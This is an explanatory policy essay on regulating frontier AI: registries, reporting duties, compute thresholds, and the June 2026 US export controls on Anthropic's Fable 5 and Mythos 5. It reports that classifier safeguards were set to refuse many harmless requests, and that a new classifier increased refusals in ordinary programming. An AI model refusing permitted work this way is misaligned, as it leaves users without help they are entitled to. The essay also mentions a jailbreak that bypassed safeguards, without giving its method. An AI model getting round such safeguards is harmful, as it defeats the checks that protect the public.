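# Registration, Export Controls and Innovation in the Regulation of Frontier AI Models

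## How a government can learn about an AI model or restrict it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, and governments have several ways to find out what the models can do or to limit who receives them. These range in severity from a duty to register that a model exists to a ban on training, releasing or exporting a model without official permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to particular AI models for the first time, in an order to Anthropic, and withdrew them the same month.

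Supporters of such measures want the government to know what the most capable models can do, and sometimes want to keep those models from foreign rivals. Developers and their allies answer that compulsory registration, testing or export licences would slow the work that keeps a country ahead. The dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about facts, such as how much the rules burden developers and slow their work, and whether controls hold rivals back.

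### Models, weights and access

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes models up to a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. Under either definition, a model can drop out of the category without changing, because newer models overtake it. This is awkward for legislators, who need a threshold that developers can check in advance.

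At the end of training, a developer has what is essentially a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the design that arranges them can run the model on their own computers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights and sell remote access. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how a customer of such a company sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back without ever seeing the weights or the source code.

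A rule written for one of these arrangements can easily miss the others. A ban on sending weights abroad does not cover a foreign customer who uses a model hosted in an American data centre. A rule about customer accounts is useless against a downloaded copy, because the developer cannot recall the file. A duty that begins at public release does not apply to a model that its developer uses only in-house. Even if the weights are secure, others can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, did this to its models.

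### From registration to licensing

Registration is the least demanding option. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file an entry in a national database before deploying a qualifying model, and confirm or correct it twice a year. The entry would include the developer's identity, the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, and an outline of its design. The government could not reject an entry, because the scheme excludes licensing and compulsory standards, but it could fine developers that fail to register. Businesses would also have to check that any frontier model they use is registered, so an unregistered model would lose much of its market.

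McKernon and colleagues would also collect details of security measures and the results of the developer's own tests. This goes beyond basic facts about a model, so a law that demands it is better called a reporting requirement. Such a requirement often applies for as long as the model is in use. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, providers of the largest models must notify the European Commission and report serious incidents. They must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. A report covers only what the developer has found, so the government learns little if the developer tested badly or did not look. The authority can penalise a late or false report, but a reporting duty alone gives it no power to stop the model.

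Pre-release access lets government testers use a model before the public or other customers can. In the United States, the main civilian body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release, and that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Access to these versions matters because a tester whose requests are refused learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

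A second route is through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold to become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access, for example to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement.

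Some steps in this process are voluntary and others are not. "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quoted. He is right about the label, which rests on tests that a developer can neither see nor contest. He also acknowledges that a developer may decline to provide access, and the order sets no penalty for declining. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies this as a weakness because if major developers stay out, their models go unexamined.

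Under licensing, a developer must apply to the authority and may not go ahead until it agrees. The government can require any information it wants as part of the application, and it can refuse the application or approve it with conditions. A single statute can use both registration and licensing. The EU's chemicals law, which McKernon and colleagues use as a comparison, requires companies to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year and to get special authorisation for substances of high concern.

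### Counting operations

Each of these duties needs a rule about which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The two recurring thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, used by the EU, and 10^26 FLOP, which US rule-makers have preferred.

The count is easier to estimate than one might expect. Training shows a model text in small pieces called tokens, each about as long as a short word. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for every parameter, that is, for every one of the model's weights. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, or four operations per parameter. Hence the approximation that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend to European regulators:

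training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take a model with one trillion active parameters and a training text of 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 10^26

A model with 200 billion active parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens comes out ten times lower:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

The formula counts only "active" parameters because some designs, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters on any one token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more. One can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed achieved in practice (usually 20 to 60 per cent). The two methods agree to within a factor of two, which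 is close enough for research but can leave a developer unsure whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

Compute has advantages as a trigger for regulatory duties. A developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the amount without seeing the model's design. Training with more compute also costs more, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them.

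Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it is probably getting poorer. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations each year, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most widely discussed threat to rules based on training compute. Developers can also build on existing models. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and distillation can yield a comparable model for much less than the original model cost. Training compute also excludes inference, the computing done each time a model answers. A model that works on a problem for an hour can solve things that it cannot solve in a second, yet its training compute is the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

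Thresholds can also catch models that no longer matter. Erben and colleagues thought 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests how hard it is to plan a regulator's workload. Regulators have reason to lower the threshold over time as algorithms improve, but also to raise it if they have few staff. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators stop trying to track a fixed level of ability and use compute only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for a closer look. The EU's law leaves room for this, since regulators may also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

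That seems the most defensible use of the number. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by measuring hacking ability directly, but the test cannot be run until the model exists, and developers cannot run it themselves because it is classified.

### How export control works

Registration, reporting, testing and domestic licensing all concern a developer's dealings with its own government. Export controls restrict who may receive an item but leave its maker free to build it and sell it to fellow citizens. In the United States, the authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers controls on "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software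 and technology with military uses. It reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and what for. Officials often review applications with a "presumption of approval" for some destinations and a "presumption of denial" for others. An exporter that meets set conditions can use a licence exception instead of applying. In 2025 BIS handled about 30,500 applications, taking 62 days on average.

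For a few months, model weights were on the export control list. A January 2025 rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained on more than 10^26 operations to any country (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen friendly countries and territories were exempt if they stored the weights securely. Almost everyone else faced a presumption of denial. Open-weight models were exempt because rivals could already download them. So were closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model, because rivals could download that one instead. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

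Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an engineer from Shanghai reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, that counts as an export to China. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot readily read. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and the rule matters most when these employees handle model weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

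The export rules leave large parts of AI uncovered for two reasons. The first is that eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes most unclassified software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, which is ordinarily read to include open weights.

The law on remote access is less settled. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered foreign customers who used software on an American server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, but said there "may be export of technology". The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a determined user extract much of what the model can do. Congress may settle the matter. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported that in January 2026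 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which then went to the Senate. The bill targets Chinese use of American chips through overseas data centres, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that it could also change how BIS interprets its powers over AI models.

BIS can restrict exports without publishing a rule. In what are known as is-informed letters, it tells a single company that it now needs a licence for specified exports, including exports of previously uncontrolled items. BIS sent these letters to chip companies in 2022, before the public restrictions on chip sales to China that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer cited in the article objected that these newly controlled items do not appear on any public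 control list, so other exporters cannot tell what the government now considers dangerous.

The power to require a licence by letter has legal limits. One of its bases, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. After a company receives a letter under that section, BIS reviews its licence application with a presumption of denial, and the company can use only one licence exception, for certain government purposes. The Commerce Department cited this section to Anthropic in June 2026.

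## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to put on general sale. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples from the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the model had found by then, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud division, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

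Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street chief executives that month to warn them about Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over a military contract. The company wanted to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

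Worry about models like Mythos led to a draft executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) traced the reversal to objections from some technology executives and a top Trump adviser. Trump had discussed the draft with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar" who still advised the White House.

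### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. The main change was the time allowed for government testing. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the final text allows up to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

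The text the White House published gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build the classified benchmark of hacking ability and design the voluntary framework with developers. Developers could also use the framework to ask whether a model still in development would count as covered, and to help officials choose the trusted partners. Government access has to come with protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The 30 days run before the model goes to trusted partners, so the gap between the government's first access and a public release could be much longer.

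The clause that disclaims mandatory licensing covers only "this section" of the order, so it is not a general ban. It stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section, but they keep any power they have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control over exports. A later section expressly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency".

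Most of the remaining provisions are about defence against hacking. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, was to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. The White House said in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

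### Release and shutdown

By early June a second dispute had begun over who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and officials had approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point. A person close to Anthropic says it cut off the South Korean company's access when asked and that no threat was needed. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release.

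That release came on June 9. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone. Its protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests that look like attempts at hacking. Anthropic set them to refuse many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error, and warned at the launch that no safeguard could stop every jailbreak. (Some later summaries blur the dates. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), for instance, calls the April model Mythos 5, which did not come out until June.)

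Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable, after testers from the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. In a weaker account from Anthropic's side, the company told officials about the planned release several times and they did not object.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to take it to Bessent. He did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan, and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five more companies contacted senior officials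 that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which officials cited a "national security threat", without elaborating, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic could also have met the demand by fixing the jailbreak. The 90 minutes came before the formal order, although some summaries wrongly describe them as the time allowed for complying with it.

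The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He invoked the Export Control Reform Act, and lawyers immediately questioned whether it covers a model that customers only use remotely.

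The letter's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

### What the jailbreak exposed

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence as a "narrow" jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

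Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller account. The company had given the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The account also disclosed, as the first statement had not, that in one case Fable had written code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried on that task could do the same, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

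This account comes from an interested party. Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the models while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed its best product back. It does have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with its contents, though she was shown the report by Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

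Officials maintained that the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous capabilities, and they also complained about Anthropic's attitude. "They screwed us," one told Axios (*"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*, 2026). In the same article, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, which a source close to the company denied. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

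In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because the other departments that review licence applications do not have to approve is-informed letters.

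Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's test concerns what the jailbreak actually produced, and the company has offered more public evidence on that than the government has. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. If officials feared that a breach of Fable's safeguards might give access to the full abilities of the underlying model, showing that weaker models could reproduce the first few results does not rule that out, but the fear is not evidence that anyone had got further. None of the officials quoted in these reports specified which dangerous capabilities the jailbreak had unlocked.

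### The partial approval and the lifting

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks appeared to have stalled by June 16. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic did not sue, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to the models, filed a challenge to the order.

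The first concession came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations named in an annex or to their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 therefore returned for a list of known users before the version with more safeguards, which stayed unavailable because anyone could sign up for it.

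On June 30, eighteen days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick attached three conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

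Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of four commitments, and noted that some of them continued work it was already doing:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
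- The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and tell the government about them. It will share the safeguards it builds in response, show officials its threat reports before publication, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June 2 order.
- It will create teams for joint research on the government's priorities and supply a "significant" amount of computing power, which it did not quantify.
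- It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The company had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

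Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 resumed only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to its other partners in the US and abroad. By October 6 the company had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and was inviting security professionals to apply for it through a programme with three levels of access.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

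While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

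The preview began with around 20 companies on June 26, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the government's role more mildly than Altman's memo did, calling the participants partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people defending against attacks. It said it had agreed to the process because this seemed the surest way to reach a broad release within weeks.

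CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a statement from a White House official who rejected the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official also cited the June 2 order as barring mandatory licensing, which is a broader reading than the clause supports.

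OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI never received an export control letter, and the June 2 order did not require it to wait. But it agreed to the limits two weeks after Commerce had shown that it could use export controls against a competitor. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the order. Critics were already calling this a de facto licensing regime.

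### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). National security does not fully explain the secrecy. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) pointed out that the benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not.

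What the public knows of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Open models are exempt, so a model such as Kimi K2.7 would fall outside the framework regardless of its hacking ability. However, Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models.

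Companies that were not at the briefing can hardly volunteer for a review whose terms they have not seen, and people in the industry told Semafor that such firms might stay out for that reason (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). The officials had spoken of a public event later in August to promote the framework. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The text was still not public on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

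## The case for mandatory registration and reporting

Officials learned what they knew about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before release from Anthropic and OpenAI. No federal law required either company to disclose that it was training such a model. Supporters of mandatory registration think national policy should not depend on companies volunteering this information. They argue that a government cannot judge a model's risk, respond to an emergency involving it or write a sensible rule about it without knowing that it exists.

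Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made this case in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They complained that policymakers' knowledge of such models was "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose". Developers, too, could only guess what their rivals were building. The models also had abilities that nobody had predicted, which made it hard to say in advance what rules they would need. The paper therefore called for a registry rather than safety standards, so that officials would have enough information, and enough practice in reading it, to act "if and when systemic effects are discovered".

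Hadfield and colleagues also made a democratic argument. They thought it "not democratically legitimate" for only the companies to have the information needed to decide how fast the technology spreads or which tests should come before release, because those decisions affect everyone.

Corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to register. McKernon and colleagues point out that a company that registers must name an agent to accept legal papers, so that regulators and injured parties know whom to sue. These precedents support mandatory registration, but many of them require more than filling out a form. American officials inspect the pathogen laboratories and run background checks on key staff, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects makers of products that contain nuclear material. Without inspections, regulators running an AI registry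 would have to rely much more on what developers tell them.

The people behind the proposal have ties to the AI industry. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, when he signed it. In August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin reported for Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. According to Anthropic, he had been a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, since January. He had argued for a registry well before he held either post, so the proposal is hard to read as lobbying for an employer. But the case comes from a fairly small circle. Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal's two most detailed sequels, one on registries with McKernon and colleagues, and one on reporting, *Responsible Reporting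 for Frontier AI Development*, with Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). Three people on the reporting paper did the work at Google DeepMind.

### Which models, and what the entry contains

The 2023 proposal would have set the threshold slightly above GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues offer example numbers, which they chose to leave out every model deployed before 2024. A developer would register a model that met any one of these conditions:

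- training with at least 10^26 operations
- training on at least 10^14 tokens
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- training with at least 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model had proved able to make dangerous work in one easier. The fields include biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

The conditions on data and size cover some models that a compute threshold would miss. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. This is below the compute threshold, but the developer would still have to register the model because of the amount of training data. The last condition is out of date. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 400 times as much compute as that condition requires, and by Anthropic's account even Claude Haiku 4.5 can write exploit code. A registry with this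 rule would probably include many models well behind the frontier, which McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid.

They also try to keep developers from filing a new entry for every minor variant. Related models would form a "family", and the entry would describe the most capable member. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous maximum for size, compute or data by 20 per cent. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. After two years, a new version would have to start a new family, to account for improvements in algorithms.

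Besides the technical description, the developer would give an emergency contact, explain in plain words what the model is for, and state whether its weights are open. It would also describe how it watches for misuse after release and at what point it would alert the authorities. The registry would not prescribe any tests, because the authors thought existing methods were too immature.

The deadline, just before public deployment, is harder to reconcile with the argument for a registry. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm earlier, for example if someone steals its weights or its developer loses control of it during testing. They chose the later date because early information is unreliable and developers train many models that they never release. But that date leaves out models that a company uses only in-house. If the worry is about models whose existence officials do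 not suspect, the duty to register has to start with training.

### Secrecy and enforcement

Developers fear that a registry would leak their trade secrets to competitors. Under the 2023 proposal, the weights and training data would never leave the company, and officials would receive only descriptions, in confidence. McKernon and colleagues would let only approved people in government see the entries. The public could look up only whether a model was registered. They note that test results could help someone misuse a model, and that the location of a data centre could help a saboteur or thief.

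This secrecy weakens the democratic argument, because officials would know more while voters would know only that an entry existed. McKernon and colleagues list less public scrutiny as one reason a private registry would be easier to set up. The 2023 proposal is a little more open, since it would protect trade secrets "as appropriate" and share other information with the public.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing different information with different recipients, according to who needs it. Only government would receive details of how a developer builds its models, including current and planned training runs. Information about risks and the measures taken against them would also go to independent experts and other developers. This would include test results, accidents and "near misses", meaning failures that could have caused harm but did not. To prevent free-riding, a company would receive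 such reports only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues concede that sorting the information is difficult in practice. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure, but it may also improve the product.

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce the duty. Businesses would have to verify that any model above the threshold was registered before using it, and would face fines if they did not. Similar duties already apply to banks, which must check their customers' identities, and to American pharmacies, which must check that prescriptions for controlled drugs come from licensed practitioners. The state would need few inspectors, because customers would have their own reason to ask for proof of registration, which a digital certificate could supply. McKernon and colleagues would not pursue members of the public. As a second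 line of enforcement, they would fine developers a share of annual turnover, because a fixed fine that would ruin a small team might not deter a large company.

Customer checks suit a company that sells a model to other businesses. They don't cover systems kept in-house, which have no customers, and they do little to stop criminals from using a downloaded model. Hadfield and colleagues expected most of those who complied to be harmless, and thought this useful because anyone who evaded such a light duty would deserve a closer look. For that to work, officials need some other way to find the evaders.

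### The 2023 order and the quarterly reports

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the US government the beginnings of another approach. It required companies to report on large models and the computing clusters capable of training them. The order needed no new legislation from Congress because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence.

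The order applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, which can be dangerous even when small. Developers had to tell the government about current or planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power.

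BIS collected the first answers through a compulsory survey sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11, it proposed regular reports in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

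The rule would also have covered any cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. The two thresholds fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A cluster at the threshold, running at the usual 20 to 60 per cent of top speed, could train a reportable model in roughly three to eight weeks. If its owner reported no training on it, officials would know whom to ask. The check is far from perfect, because the owner is often the developer, but it applies even if the model never reaches customers.

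The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the reporting rule's purpose in two ways. In its announcement, it called the information vital for ensuring that AI would "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule set no such standards. Because the notice itself had to satisfy the Defense Production Act, BIS presented the reports there as a study of industry. It reasoned that military suppliers would need these models, so the government had to know which ones existed, whether they were dependable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential under the Act.

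At that time, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The low number complicates the claim that governments do not know who is building these models. BIS had drawn up its survey list without a registry, but it lacked knowledge of the companies' plans, security and test results. The case for compulsory reporting is stronger as a way to obtain that information than as a way to identify developers.

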